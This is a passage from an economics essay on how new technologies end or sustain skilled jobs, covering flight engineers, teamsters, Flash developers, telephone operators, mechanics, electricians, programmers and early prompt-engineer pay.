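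Some measures only divided the loss among more people. In 1909 the union took 6% of working members' earnings and paid $7 a week to married men without work and $5 to single men. By August it had spent $266,000 this way. The payments helped people through a bad year but could not restore the premium. In 1924 a hand blower earned about $7 a day, the same as in 1907, while pay in most other trades had more than doubled.

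Across these trades, Barnett found that unions were much better at protecting the pay of workers who stayed than at saving jobs. A rule that raises the cost of using a machine can protect pay only where employers cannot move the work elsewhere. Chicago builders, for example, could buy stone that quarries had already cut, and jar makers could turn to nonunion factories.

### The third seat in the cockpit

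In the 1940s, an airliner on a long route might carry a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Radio operators lost their jobs as voice radio let pilots talk to the ground without Morse code. Navigators followed as electronic equipment took over their calculations. Flight engineers lasted longer, and for many years a federal staffing rule kept them on board. Airlines could not avoid that rule the way a manufacturer might avoid a union, by moving work to a nonunion factory.

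McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, trace the flight engineer's job to 1933, when Pan American started carrying a mechanic on some planes to make repairs in flight or at remote airfields. By 1947, the airlines were arguing that domestic flights no longer needed an engineer to fix the plane, control the engines or watch the fuel. Unions replied that four-engine planes, heavier traffic and constant radio contact were tiring pilots. In 1948 the government required a flight engineer on every airliner certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds.

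The rule depended on a plane's weight, not the work in its cockpit, so it also covered the first big jets ten years later. It put engineers in a strong position to bargain over pay. Suppose a flight costs $10,000, including $300 for the engineer. If the law requires an engineer, a 10% raise adds $30, or 0.3% of the cost of the flight, so the airline cuts hardly any flights. Without the law, the airline compares the whole $300 with the cost of equipment that lets two pilots do the work. If the equipment costs $250 a flight, even a 10% pay cut, to $270, will not save the job.

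A rule can require a third person in the cockpit without specifying who it must be. Pilots and flight engineers fought over the third seat, and in 1961 the National Mediation Board decided in the pilots' favor at one airline. Engineers at other airlines had reason to worry, and strikes and other labor disputes followed. The union that wins such a fight may get most of the benefit, as the bottle blowers had found when they competed with the Flint Glass Workers for machine jobs.

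In 1965 the government dropped the weight rule for newer types of plane and began judging crew size by the workload in the cockpit. It approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year and the Boeing 737 in 1967. The 737 is a good test of what union contracts could do, because airlines flew it with different crews. According to McLucas and colleagues, arbitrators gave United's 737s a third crew member in 1970, and three smaller airlines followed. In 1971 another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to use two, because its flights were in good weather and light traffic. Pilots at Frontier gave up the third seat in 1976. Pilots at Wien, an Alaskan airline, went on strike when the company removed the third crew member in 1977, and accepted a crew of two in 1979.

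United received its first 737 in 1968 and flew the type with three people until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*. *Aviation's Safeguard*, by ALPA, the main American pilots' union, partly credits the union's own policy for the three-person crews on early 737s. The technology was the same at Aloha and United, so bargaining and local conditions must explain most of the extra thirteen years at United. But in the cases that reached arbitration, the third person was by then another pilot, so the contracts did more to create work for pilots than to preserve flight engineers' skills.

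It was harder to settle whether the third person made flying safer. A 1969 study by United and the pilots' union found that a third crew member noticed more nearby aircraft and more missed procedures. In 1981 Boeing reported that jets with two pilots had a better safety record, but a critic at Western Airlines argued that Boeing had chosen its accidents in a way that favored two-pilot crews. Pilots also tended to trust the crew size they were used to.

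President Reagan appointed the task force in March 1981 to decide whether the DC-9-80 and future planes such as the Boeing 757 and 767 needed a third crew member. In 120 days, its three members held ten days of hearings, rode in cockpits and had experts reexamine the accident data. They concluded that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that a third crew member would not make it safer. They thought two pilots could also fly the new Boeings safely, subject to the usual tests. They agreed that crews faced too many distractions, but recommended removing the distractions instead of adding a person.

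The decision eliminated the third crew member's job only gradually. In 1980, planes with two-person crews made up only about 24% of the scheduled American fleet, so airlines still needed a third person on the rest. The job could last until airlines retired those planes. New workers had much worse prospects, because the next generation of planes needed only two crew members.

The regulation and the contracts clearly delayed the end of the third seat, and the bargaining example shows how they could also have held up pay. Any extra pay was not a scarcity rent, because it came from a rule that would have applied however many people had the skill. It could therefore disappear as soon as the rule changed, even if no newcomer had learned the job. Unions are now fighting to keep the second seat too. In *A Gamble with Safety* (2024), the pilots' union ALPA opposes plans to fly with fewer than two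 pilots on the flight deck, which it says passenger and cargo airlines are investigating.

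## Pay and careers while a skill is dying

A federal staffing rule helped keep flight engineers in work after airlines thought they could do without them. Pay can rise in a dying job even without such a rule, because young people stop training for it. In the earlier example of a trade with 1,000 workers and 50 retirements a year, suppose news of a machine that might replace them cuts the number joining from 50 a year to 25. Four years later the machine still hasn't arrived and employers want as much work done as before, but only 900 workers are left. If each 1% rise in pay reduces the number of workers employers want by about 1%, pay ends up about 10% higher. Rising pay is therefore not good evidence that a trade has a future.

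In *Obsolescence Rents*, Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues (2024) call this extra pay an obsolescence rent. People earn it for working in a job that newcomers avoid because they expect the job to end.

### Why the young need more pay than the old

In their model, people work for two periods, first when young and then when old. A new technology will reduce the demand for one job, and everyone knows this could happen but not when. A young person takes the job if

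w + δ × E(w′) > (1 + δ) × ϑ

Here w is pay now, E(w′) is expected pay in the second period, and ϑ is the lowest pay this person would accept for the work if it were secure. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, reflects how much future pay counts relative to present pay.

Suppose ϑ is $100 a day, with no discounting. There is a 30% chance that the technology arrives by the second half of the person's career and cuts pay to $60. Otherwise pay stays at the starting wage, w. Expected pay has to average $100 over the two halves, so w + 0.7w + 0.3 × 60 = 200, which gives a starting wage of about $107. The obsolescence rent is about $7 a day.

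For the young person, the $7 only makes up for the risk. An older person who wants one last job before retiring does not face that risk and would do the work for $100, so the $7 is a gain. The threat therefore attracts older workers and deters young ones. In a broadcast on GBH (2024), Kevin Lang, one of the four economists, describes an older worker in a badly paid job who sees that truck drivers earn high wages and decides to become one.

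The rent, or extra pay, exists because people can get stuck in a job. If the young person has a 50% chance of being able to change jobs freely later, the wage needed falls from $107 to $104. If everyone can always change jobs, the rent disappears.

The model has three stages, which differ in pay, employment and age.

| Stage | People in the job | Pay | Age of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody expects the technology | most | middle | evenly spread |
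| People expect it but don't know when | fewer | highest | older |
| It has arrived | fewest | lowest | evenly spread again, in time |

Pay is lowest just after the technology arrives, because many people who chose the job earlier cannot leave. It partly recovers as they retire, but stays below its original level because employers need fewer people and can fill the jobs with those who mind the work least.

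A workforce also ages when employers stop hiring, so ageing alone does not show that workers fear for the job's future. The model's more unusual prediction is that older people from other jobs become more likely to join. If enough people can change jobs, the number of older workers can rise while total employment falls.

### Horse teamsters

Teamsters drove the horse-drawn wagons that hauled goods around cities. Thomas Edison said in 1895 that it was only a matter of time before motors replaced the horses, but Americans had registered only about 10,000 motor trucks by 1910. That number rose to 250,000 in 1916 and more than a million in 1920. During that decade, it was clear that trucks worked but not when they would be worth buying. In a 1913 comparison in *Scientific American*, horses could haul some loads farther per dollar than gasoline trucks, but not as far as electric trucks. Cavounidis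 and colleagues therefore treat roughly 1910 to 1919 as the stage when people expected the technology but did not know when it would arrive.

They counted teamsters from the job descriptions in census records and found 421,983 in 1910, 350,657 in 1920 and 177,815 in 1930. The 17% fall in the 1910s, before trucks had replaced most wagons, fits the model, but an official count shows a fall of only about 5%. Teamsters' share of employed men fell by about a fifth in the 1910s, but it had fallen by about as much in the 1900s, when there were hardly any trucks, so something else was probably already shrinking the trade.

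The evidence on age is stronger. The researchers followed men from one census to the next and compared their job changes in 1910–20 with those in 1900–10. Men who were 20 at the start of the decade and not yet teamsters were only about 66% as likely to become teamsters as men of that age had been ten years earlier. The oldest men were more likely to become teamsters than before. Young teamsters had become less likely to stay in the job, and the oldest had become more likely to stay. Laboring, the job teamsters most often came from, showed only a slight age pattern, so the change among teamsters did not just reflect a general change in older men's willingness to switch jobs.

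The researchers compared union pay scales for teamsters driving two-horse teams in Boston, Chicago, New York, St. Louis and San Francisco with those of workers who had earned similar pay in the late 1890s, such as building laborers, carpenters and painters. Teamsters' relative pay was 8.1% higher in 1919 than in 1913–16, though this estimate is only marginally significant. Their relative pay then fell by 19.8% in a single year and did not clearly recover, leaving it more than 10% below its 1913–16 level.

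The wage rise is the weakest part of the test. The pay data start in 1913, after the threat had supposedly begun, so they can't show what teamsters earned beforehand. Pay started to climb in 1917, when the United States entered the First World War, and newspapers were cautious about trucks replacing horses until the war ended. The researchers note that rail freight was roughly flat from 1916 to 1920, which makes a wartime boom in hauling less likely. But rail freight does not measure deliveries within cities or shortages of labor. Union pay scales are also an imperfect guide to what most teamsters earned, since the main union's membership in 1920 was less than 30% of the number of teamsters.

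When trucks took over, younger teamsters were more likely to move into driving them. Of the teamsters who left for other work during the 1920s, 13% of those aged 26 to 35 in 1930 became truck or tractor drivers, compared with 5% of those aged 56 to 65. The older men were about twice as likely to become farmers, and many others became laborers. A man who became a teamster at 58 in 1911 could have retired before pay collapsed, but one who started at 45 that year would have been in his early fifties when pay fell.

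In a 2023 version of the paper, Cavounidis and colleagues also looked at dressmakers and milliners, who lost their work to ready-made clothing. The workforce in these trades aged in a similar way, but there were no wage data to compare.

The 2024 version adds a modern test using estimates, first released in 2013, of how likely computers were to replace each occupation by 2030. From 2005 to 2019, employment grew about 3.5% a year more slowly in an occupation with a 100% estimated risk than in one with no risk. Weekly earnings in the high-risk occupation grew about 0.4% a year faster, or about 5% over the 14 years, and its workers' average age rose by almost a year more.

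These results match the model, but the pay gap over the full period shrinks and is no longer clearly different from zero when the researchers control for workers' age, education and other characteristics. With the same controls, the evidence for a gap is stronger in 2013–2019. But many of the high-risk occupations are low-paid, so minimum wage increases could have raised their pay for reasons unrelated to computers.

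### Flash developers after Apple's announcement

Teamsters had years of uncertain warning, but developers who used Flash, the web animation tool, got theirs on April 29, 2010, when Apple's chief executive, Steve Jobs, published a letter saying that the iPhone and iPad would not support it. Horton and Tambe (2025), in *The death of a technical skill*, studied what happened next on a large online marketplace for freelance work. Employers there label each job with the skills it needs, and the site records applications, hourly pay and hours worked. Most of the detailed figures here come from Horton and Tambe's 2020 draft.

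Job openings that required Flash fell by more than 80% between 2010 and 2015, relative to openings for PHP, a programming language that stayed popular. Average hourly pay for Flash jobs held steady, although one would expect developers to compete for the remaining jobs and accept less. The number of applicants per opening also stayed about the same, and employers did not find the jobs easier to fill.

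Pay held up because developers left Flash work about as quickly as the jobs disappeared. Soon more people were leaving than starting, and departures peaked about five months after the letter, while there were still plenty of openings. Those who stayed went from about 40 hours of Flash work a month to nearly 60. Few outsiders would have seen the decline coming from the news alone. That August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that demand for Flash workers was rising.

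To see what happened to individuals, Horton and Tambe compared 1,397 developers who had worked with Flash before the letter with 1,342 who had not, matching them on earlier pay, hours and experience. They then estimated

y = β × (Flash × After) + γ + δ + ε

where y is a person's pay or hours in a given month, Flash marks those who had used it, and After marks months following the letter. The terms γ and δ remove fixed differences between people and changes that affected everyone in a given month, and ε covers whatever is left. The coefficient β therefore measures how the Flash group's pay or hours changed relative to the comparison group.

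Average hourly pay did not change. Hours fell by about 10% for developers with any Flash experience, and by about 20% for someone who had worked only with Flash. A specialist who used to bill 100 hours a month at $20 an hour would bill 80 and earn $1,600 instead of $2,000. The 20% is partly an extrapolation, because the average developer in the group had spent only about a quarter of their hours on Flash. The other work these developers already did also partly explains why average hourly pay stayed flat.

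Developers who were younger, less specialized or had another skill to fall back on left fastest. The researchers estimated developers' ages from the year they finished school and divided them into thirds by age. The oldest third lost both pay and hours, while the youngest third, if anything, gained. Developers who knew HTML5, the technology that took over much of Flash's work, worked more hours after the letter than other Flash developers, while those whose skills were mostly in other Adobe products worked fewer.

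### Learning as part of the pay

Horton and Tambe argue that developers had counted learning as part of their compensation. Suppose Flash work pays $20 an hour and each hour also teaches something worth $5 in future earnings. A job using another skill offers the same wage and equally valuable learning. When Apple makes the future of Flash doubtful, the learning from an hour of Flash work might be worth only $1. The wage is still $20, but the combined value has fallen from $25 to $21, so a developer with a long career ahead will switch unless a Flash employer offers $24. A developer about to retire never counted on the learning and can stay at $20.

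Developers' job bids support this. After the letter, younger and middle-aged developers asked for more money for Flash jobs than for other work, while the oldest showed no clear difference. In 2017 the researchers also surveyed 186 former Flash developers. Most said they had adjusted by learning new skills, mainly through paid projects, and they said they were willing to lower their rates to get such projects. The survey did not include people who had left the platform, and respondents may not have remembered their reasons accurately after seven years.

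A small model in the draft shows why the wage of a dying skill can go either way. Suppose a beginner produces 80% as much as an experienced worker, and future pay counts for 90% as much as present pay. If employers still need some newcomers, they have to compensate them for becoming beginners again in another skill later. The premium over other skills is

(1 − y) / y × β = 0.2 / 0.8 × 0.9 = 22.5%

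where y is the beginner's output and β, here, is the weight on future pay. If demand falls so far that employers can manage with the experienced workers they already have, they need offer only enough to keep them. Those workers would produce 80% as much in a new skill, so pay can fall to 20% below the usual wage. The same skill can therefore pay 22.5% more or 20% less, depending on whether employers still need newcomers.

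Horton and Tambe think Flash was closer to the case in which newcomers were still needed. The number of people on the platform who had used Flash for paid work rose from 1,871 before the letter to 5,640 by the end of the data. Still, the wage stayed flat, while the model predicts a rise. One likely reason is that switching was easier than the model assumes. Experience with Flash raised developers' pay on other work by about two-thirds as much as experience with other skills did, so they did not have to start again as beginners.

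Freelancers on short projects can switch skills more easily than most employees. Where workers need years of formal training or an employer's permission to try something new, the supply of people with a dying skill would shrink more slowly, and their pay would be more likely to drop.

### Telephone operators

Horton and Tambe studied a single announcement, but American telephone operators lost their work to dial telephones city by city over several decades. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the new technology from other changes. Operators, nearly all of them young women, connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Dialing set off switches at the telephone exchange, so a local call needed no operator.

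AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network, began recommending mechanical switching for large cities in 1917, but its regional companies decided when to install it. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to date the changeovers. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar factory town ten miles away, didn't switch until March 1939.

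Suppose two similar cities each had 100 young operators in 1920. In 1930 the city with dial telephones has 30 and the city without them has 90. Ten jobs would probably have gone anyway, so dial cut the number from 90 to 30, a fall of two-thirds. Feigenbaum and Gross made this kind of comparison across 2,845 cities with up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched to dial by 1940. A city's size was the best predictor of when it switched, so they allowed cities of different sizes to follow different trends. They also found that employment, marriage and schooling had been changing in similar ways in cities with and without dial.

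After a city switched to dial telephones, the number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators there fell by 50–80%. National totals did not reflect these losses for years because the network was growing and many cities still connected calls by hand. By 1930, 32% of the telephones in AT&T's network had dials, but the industry employed 182,000 operators, 35% more than in 1920.

The telephone operator workforce aged too. Young white American-born women made up 68% of operators in 1920 and 28% in 1940. In this case, part of the reason was that calls still handled by operators, such as long-distance and emergency calls, were harder, so companies wanted experienced staff.

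The women who lost their jobs are difficult to follow because many married and changed their names. Feigenbaum and Gross used user-built family trees on a genealogy website to find 27,473 operators in the census ten years later. They compared them with working women of similar age and family situation who had lived in the same neighborhood. Operators whose city had switched were less likely to still be operators or to be working at all. Those who worked were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Some found other jobs in the telephone industry, while older operators were especially likely to stop working.

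High turnover limited how many women were hurt. It ran as high as 40% a year, according to AT&T's internal memos, and an exchange needed two or three years to prepare for dial. If a company with 100 operators stopped hiring and 40% left each year, it would have 60 after one year, 36 after two and 22 after three, so it could reach the 80% cut with hardly any dismissals. The operators who remained would mostly be those who wanted to make a career of it, and they had the most to lose because few other careers were open to women at the time.

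Young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as those before them. More of them became typists and secretaries, jobs that paid about as well, or took lower-paid work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that wages for young women fell much, though wage data from the period are limited. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for workers who had become easier to hire. But in cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, or where the Great Depression had weakened demand, growth in other jobs did not fully offset the loss of operators' jobs.

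### Who lost, and what pay shows about AI jobs

The three cases differ in how much warning people had, but experienced workers bore most of the loss in each of them.

| | Teamsters | Flash developers | Telephone operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in the job | up about 8%, then down about 20% in a year | flat per hour | little evidence |
| Young people | avoided the job before trucks took over | moved to other skills | found other jobs at the same rate |
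| Who lost most | those still driving horses in 1920 | the oldest and most specialized | experienced operators, especially older ones |

In the obsolescence rent model, older workers gain from the threat of a new technology, yet in these cases they often lost the most. This can happen because they gain only if they retire before the technology arrives. Those who misjudge the date get slightly higher pay for a few years, then bear the whole loss at an age when they have little time left to benefit from retraining.

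Rising pay in an AI job could mean that employers want more workers, or that workers doubt the job will last. Employment helps distinguish the two. If pay and employment both rise, demand is probably growing. If pay rises and employment falls while employers still have plenty of work to offer, workers are probably staying away. Pay can also fall while the workforce grows, as happened with handloom weavers after 1806.

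Cavounidis and colleagues suggest that the age of the workers a job attracts may be a better sign of what workers believe. This sign would be hard to use for AI jobs, because a job that appeared three years ago has no earlier decade for comparison, and young people are the most likely to take up new kinds of work anyway. It might work better for older occupations that AI threatens, such as translation, where an unusual rise in the age of newcomers would be a warning.

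Even a clear obsolescence rent reflects only what workers expect, and expectations can be wrong. The US government's 1946 warning about flight navigators came more than a decade early. Workers may be just as wrong about AI, in either direction. If they overestimate the threat, those who take the job anyway earn extra pay for a risk that never arrives.

People may accept modest pay to work with a new AI tool because they expect the experience to be useful later. If the tools change so fast that last year's experience is worth little, they will want more money for the same work. Pay for that skill would then rise because learning it had become a worse investment, and someone who took the job for its pay might not realize this.

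Steady pay is easy to misread. A Flash specialist could keep the same hourly rate and still lose a fifth of their income because there was less work. Online job ads for AI skills can mislead in the same way, since they show what employers offer for the work they still need, but not how many hours of work people have lost.

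## Technical jobs that lasted

Flight navigators, Flash developers and telephone operators lost their work, but a list of vanished jobs cannot show how likely a new job is to vanish. Suppose someone lists ten technical jobs that disappeared within thirty years of appearing. If twelve such jobs appeared in that period, including those that lasted, a new one had an 83% chance of disappearing. If 200 appeared, the chance was 5%. The list would be the same in both cases because it leaves out the jobs that lasted.

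Lessons about which kinds of job vanish have the same weakness. Suppose 180 of the 200 new jobs consisted of one narrow task, and 9 of those vanished, along with 1 of the 20 others. Narrow jobs would then make up nine of the ten that vanished without being any riskier, since 5% of each kind vanished.

### Counting the jobs that disappeared

There seems to be no count of how many job titles once officially listed as new later dropped off the list. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) explain in *New Frontiers* that the Census Bureau does not systematically remove titles that may be extinct, because people might occasionally report them again. Its index therefore shows when a title was added but not when it fell out of use. The researchers also found that a title's use in books typically falls by 20–50% in the three to five decades after it enters the index. But people can keep doing the same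 work under another name.

Althobaiti, Alabdulkareem and colleagues (2022) come closest to a count in *Longitudinal Complex Dynamics of Labour Markets Reveal Increasing Polarisation*. They compared five editions, from 1939 to 1991, of the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which the US government used to match job seekers with vacancies. On average, 1.67% of titles appeared or disappeared each year, so about a sixth would change in ten years.

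That figure covers both old and new titles, and much of the change came from editing. Between 1965 and 1977 the dictionary shrank from 29,856 entries to 12,625, but the number of entries with distinct descriptions rose from 11,312 to 11,996. According to the introduction to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* (1991), the 1977 edition added more than 2,100 definitions and substantially changed or combined several thousand others. Comparing titles therefore doesn't show whether a job disappeared or an editor merged its entry with another.

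Recent official lists of occupations change slowly. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), 96% of the occupations on the European Union's list stayed the same between 2018 and 2022, as did 86% on the American list that replaced the dictionary. China's list kept 90% between 2015 and 2022. These are mostly broad, established occupations, so the figures are weak evidence of how well new, specialized ones survive.

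Even the number of people in new jobs is uncertain. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites one estimate that titles added in the 1990s accounted for 11.4% of work in 2000, and another, with a different baseline, of 4.4%. Autor and colleagues (2026) report that counting titles suggests about one worker in three holds a job new since 1970, while using people's own descriptions of their work gives 18%. The gap could arise because many new titles stay small or fade, but the researchers' strict matching rules also lower the 18% figure.

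In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) checked which of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census still existed in 2010. Most did in some form, and he found only one, elevator operators, whose disappearance he could attribute mainly to automation. Telegraph operators' jobs disappeared too, but he puts them in a separate group because demand for their service fell when technology made it obsolete.

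The 1950 list is also too coarse to show the loss of many transitional jobs. It grouped airplane pilots and navigators in a single occupation, so it doesn't show the end of the navigator's job. Bessen's tally also omits the tens of thousands of men and boys who set up pins in bowling alleys until machines replaced them, presumably because the census counted them within a larger group. His result is good evidence that automation rarely eliminates broad occupations, but it doesn't show the same for new technical jobs.

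### Three jobs that grew

The jobs of car mechanic, electrician and programmer all began with a new technology that needed skilled people, and all three lasted. The table combines census counts with median pay from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The count of mechanics is from *False Alarmism* (Atkinson and Wu, 2017), a think tank report that argues for faster innovation.

| Job | Early employment | Employment in 2000 | Median yearly pay, May 2022 |
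|---|---|---|---|
| Car mechanics | almost none in 1910 | 1.8 million | about $47,000 |
| Electricians | about 130,000 in 1910 | about 740,000 | about $60,000 |
| Computer specialists | 12,000 in 1960 | 2.5 million | about $127,000 (software developers) |

Median pay for all American workers in 2022 was about $46,000. Mechanics earned almost exactly that, electricians about 30% more and software developers nearly three times as much. A job can therefore last without a premium as large as the early chauffeur-mechanics earned, though one year of pay data does not show how each premium changed.

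### Car mechanics

Each car came to need much less repair work over the twentieth century, but car repair lasted as a job because the number of cars grew faster. In 1910 it would have been reasonable to expect the job to be transitional, because cars were becoming more reliable. In 1911 the United States had one chauffeur for every four or five cars. By 2000 it had 1.8 million mechanics and more than 200 million motor vehicles, or more than 110 vehicles per mechanic.

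Improvements in manufacturing created most of this work. Between 1909 and 1914, Ford cut the price of the Model T from $950 to $490, according to *Reform of the Automobile Repair Industry, 1913-1940*. Every extra car sold would later need repairs, so mechanics gained from factory productivity much as weavers had gained from cheap yarn.

Ford also tried to make repair work as predictable as factory work. It set standard times, called flat rates, for hundreds of repairs, and mechanics condemned the rates as an unfair way to make them work faster. In a 1931 letter to a trade journal, one mechanic complained that the people who set the times had worked only on spotless engines, not on cars caked in grease. Mechanics had an interest in longer times, but the difficulty was real. Unlike a factory worker, who handles the same new part all day, a mechanic works on cars of different ages with different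 faults.

Later cars had more complicated parts, and owners who could drive without mechanical knowledge had to take them to mechanics for repairs. But cars eventually became more reliable. The number of mechanics fell after 2000, and Atkinson and Wu suggest that this was partly because electronic systems removed the need for frequent tune-ups. Car repair may therefore turn out to be a transitional job that lasted a century.

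### Electricians

Electricians rose from 0.34% of American workers in 1910 to 0.57% in 2000, while construction workers as a whole fell from 4.3% to 3.0%. Most of the electricians' increase came between 1910 and 1920.

Homes and factories kept finding new uses for electricity, and each new use could require more wiring. Buildings also differ, and electricians often have to work around what earlier owners and builders did. The trade absorbed new technologies too. In 2018 the Census Bureau added "solar photovoltaic electrician" to its index, which Autor and colleagues use as an example of new expertise growing within an existing trade.

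Most American states also require electricians to have a license. The federal rule that kept a flight engineer on large airliners required airlines to employ one, but a license only limits who may do the work, so it could not have kept electricians employed if buildings had stopped needing them. Few states license car mechanics and none license programmers, yet both jobs have lasted. Licensing probably did more to raise electricians' pay, by restricting competition, than to preserve their jobs, although part of their pay advantage over mechanics must reflect differences in training and risk.

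### Programmers and the coder who hardly existed

Early computers followed instructions in numerical code, and writing it was slow and error-prone. In a report from the late 1940s, the mathematicians Herman Goldstine and John von Neumann divided the work into stages, first planning the calculation as a flow diagram and then turning each box of the diagram into machine instructions. They thought a moderately experienced person would find the second stage routine.

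Histories of computing often describe programmers, who planned programs, and lower-ranking coders, who translated the plans into machine instructions. In the 1950s, companies developed "automatic coding," in which the computer produced those instructions. According to these histories, automation eliminated the coder's job, but the programmer's job remained.

*The Myth of the Coder* argues that coding hardly existed as a separate job from programming. In 1951 someone asked the makers of the UNIVAC, an early commercial computer, how many programmers and coders it needed. A UNIVAC representative replied that they did not distinguish between the two. At a 1954 conference at MIT, only 8 of more than 50 participants said their groups made the distinction, and only Douglas Aircraft kept the jobs strictly apart. In 1959 the Department of Labor listed 13 occupations in electronic data processing,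 and none was a coder in this sense.

The article traces the popular account largely to Grace Hopper, who ran UNIVAC's automatic programming department from 1954. Many people doubted that automatic coding could compete with skilled programmers, so it was easier to promote as a replacement for lowly coders. Three articles by Hopper and her team contain about 60% of the uses of "coder" in the computing trade press from 1954 to 1960. Hopper conceded that nobody had ever clearly distinguished coders from programmers.

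Automation therefore removed mostly a task that programmers did themselves. Suppose a program takes 100 hours, 50 of them spent writing machine instructions, and a new tool cuts those 50 hours to 5. The program now takes 55 hours, and programmers have as much work as before if customers order 82% more programs. Customers ordered many times more, as computers became cheaper and spread into most kinds of business. In 1967 *Fortune* ran an article headlined "Help Wanted: 50,000 Programmers," and in 1991 the U.S. Department of Labor gave computer-related occupations their own division in its dictionary of occupations.

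Programming also survived partly because the word "programmer" was flexible. *Letting the Computer Boys Take Over* points out that it covered everyone from a narrow technical coder to an influential designer of whole systems. Webmasters, by contrast, lost their title, though many continued to do similar work.

A split like the one between planner and coder later appeared in official statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts computer programmers, who mainly write and test code, separately from software developers, who also design the software. The number of programmers fell from more than 500,000 in 2000 to fewer than 200,000 in 2022, when there were about 1.5 million developers. The narrower job shrank well before AI systems could write much software, though changes in definitions and the movement of routine work abroad explain some of the fall.

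### When automation adds jobs

Bessen offers a general explanation of why partial automation sometimes increases employment. If workers produce more per hour and competition forces firms to pass on the saving, the price falls and people buy more. The number of workers depends on whether sales grow faster than output per worker. In his model,

p = w / A and L = D(p) / A

where w is the wage, A is output per worker, p is the price, D(p) is the quantity people buy at that price and L is the number of workers. A 1% rise in A changes L by about (ε − 1)%, where ε is the elasticity of demand. If output per worker rises by 10%, employment therefore rises by about 10% when the elasticity is 2, and falls by about 5% when it is 0.5.

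Bessen's main point is that the elasticity of demand tends to fall as a product gets cheaper. Suppose a worker costs $80 a day and labor is the only cost. Customers have 10,000 possible uses for the product each day, with values spread evenly from $0 to $100, and they buy it for every use worth more than the price.

| Output per worker per day | Price | Units sold per day | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
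| 1 | $80 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | $40 | 6,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | $20 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 8 | $10 | 9,000 | 1,125 |

The first doubling of output per worker creates 1,000 jobs because many people had wanted the product but could not justify paying $80 for it. Later doublings eliminate jobs because most uses are already worth the price, so lowering it further brings in few new buyers.

American industries followed a similar path. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the amount of labor needed more than tripled. Bessen roughly estimates that the elasticity of demand fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars. Production jobs in cotton and synthetic fabrics fell from over 300,000 in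 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, although imports caused part of the loss after 1995.

The model predicts employment in an industry, not in a particular job. Cotton mills hired more people as handloom weavers lost their livelihoods, and growing demand for print and bottles helped compositors much more than glass blowers. The model also assumes that labor is the only cost. As Barnett noted, prices usually fall by less than labor costs, so sales have to respond to price more strongly than Bessen's threshold of 1 to keep everyone employed.

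Rising demand doesn't save a job if a machine takes over all of it. Automatic pinsetting made bowling cheaper and more convenient, and Atkinson and Wu describe a golden age for the sport, but the extra games created no work for human pinsetters. Bessen applied his argument to AI only for the next ten or twenty years, because after that markets might become saturated and AI might completely replace many more occupations. He expected mostly partial automation, but he based that on the AI of 2019, which could do far less than today's systems.

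### A gap in one tool or a range of problems

The technical jobs that lasted mostly involved varied problems around a technology that was spreading, while many of the jobs that disappeared made up for a single shortcoming in one tool.

| Job | What the worker did | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| Flight navigator | worked out a plane's position | instruments did it |
| Elevator operator | ran the controls | passengers pressed buttons |
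| Pinsetter | reset the pins | a machine did it |
| Car mechanic | found and fixed many kinds of fault | less per car, far more cars |
| Electrician | wired and repaired different buildings | new uses kept arriving |
| Programmer | planned, wrote and corrected programs | tools did part of it, demand grew |

A single invention removes less of a job that covers a wider range of problems. A device that determines a plane's position does nearly all of a navigator's job. When cars no longer need tune-ups, mechanics still have brakes, tires and collision damage to work on.

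Flight engineers had varied tasks, but this did not protect their jobs. They did all of the tasks in a cockpit that the manufacturer designed, so Boeing could reassign or automate every one of them in a single new model. Electricians were protected because they work in millions of existing buildings, which nobody can redesign at once. The linotype operator's job depended on a single machine, yet it lasted about eighty years because running that machine well took most of what a printer knew.

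Growing employment is not a reliable sign that a job will last, either. The number of American elevator operators rose from 497 in 1870 to 114,473 in 1950, even though self-service elevators had existed since the 1920s. By 1990 the job had all but disappeared.

It is also easy to call a job narrow after a machine has replaced it. In 1905, fixing unreliable cars would have sounded like filling a gap in an immature technology, and in 1946, finding a plane's position anywhere over an ocean could have sounded like a broad skill. In a fair test, people would sort a past list of new jobs into narrow and broad without knowing which ones lasted, and researchers would then compare the survival rates of the two groups.

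## What AI jobs and AI skills have paid since 2022

Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, employers offered high salaries for prompt engineers, who looked for wordings of prompts, the text instructions people give AI models, that produced reliable results. In early 2023 it would have been hard to say whether the job was a stopgap for one weakness in the chatbots of the time or the start of a new profession. By 2025 the title was rare. Other AI jobs and skills have held up better, though most of the evidence on their pay comes from job ads.

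### Prompt engineers

In March 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertised for a "prompt engineer & librarian" at $175,000 to $335,000 a year, according to *Someone with a 'hacker spirit' can earn over $300,000* (Thier, 2023). Most offers were lower. A recruiter quoted in *$335,000 pay offered for 'AI whisperer' jobs in red-hot market* (Los Angeles Times, 2023) said that British salaries for such jobs started at £40,000, although some candidates were asking for £200,000 to £300,000.

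The same article describes Albert Phelps, a 29-year-old history graduate at a British consultancy. On a typical day he wrote five prompts and tested them in about 50 exchanges with ChatGPT, and clients could reuse the saved versions. Many employers did not require a computing degree, but the best-paid jobs often went to people with doctorates in machine learning or ethics, or to founders of AI companies. Such people would have earned a lot anyway, so the $335,000 is weak evidence of what skill with prompts was worth.

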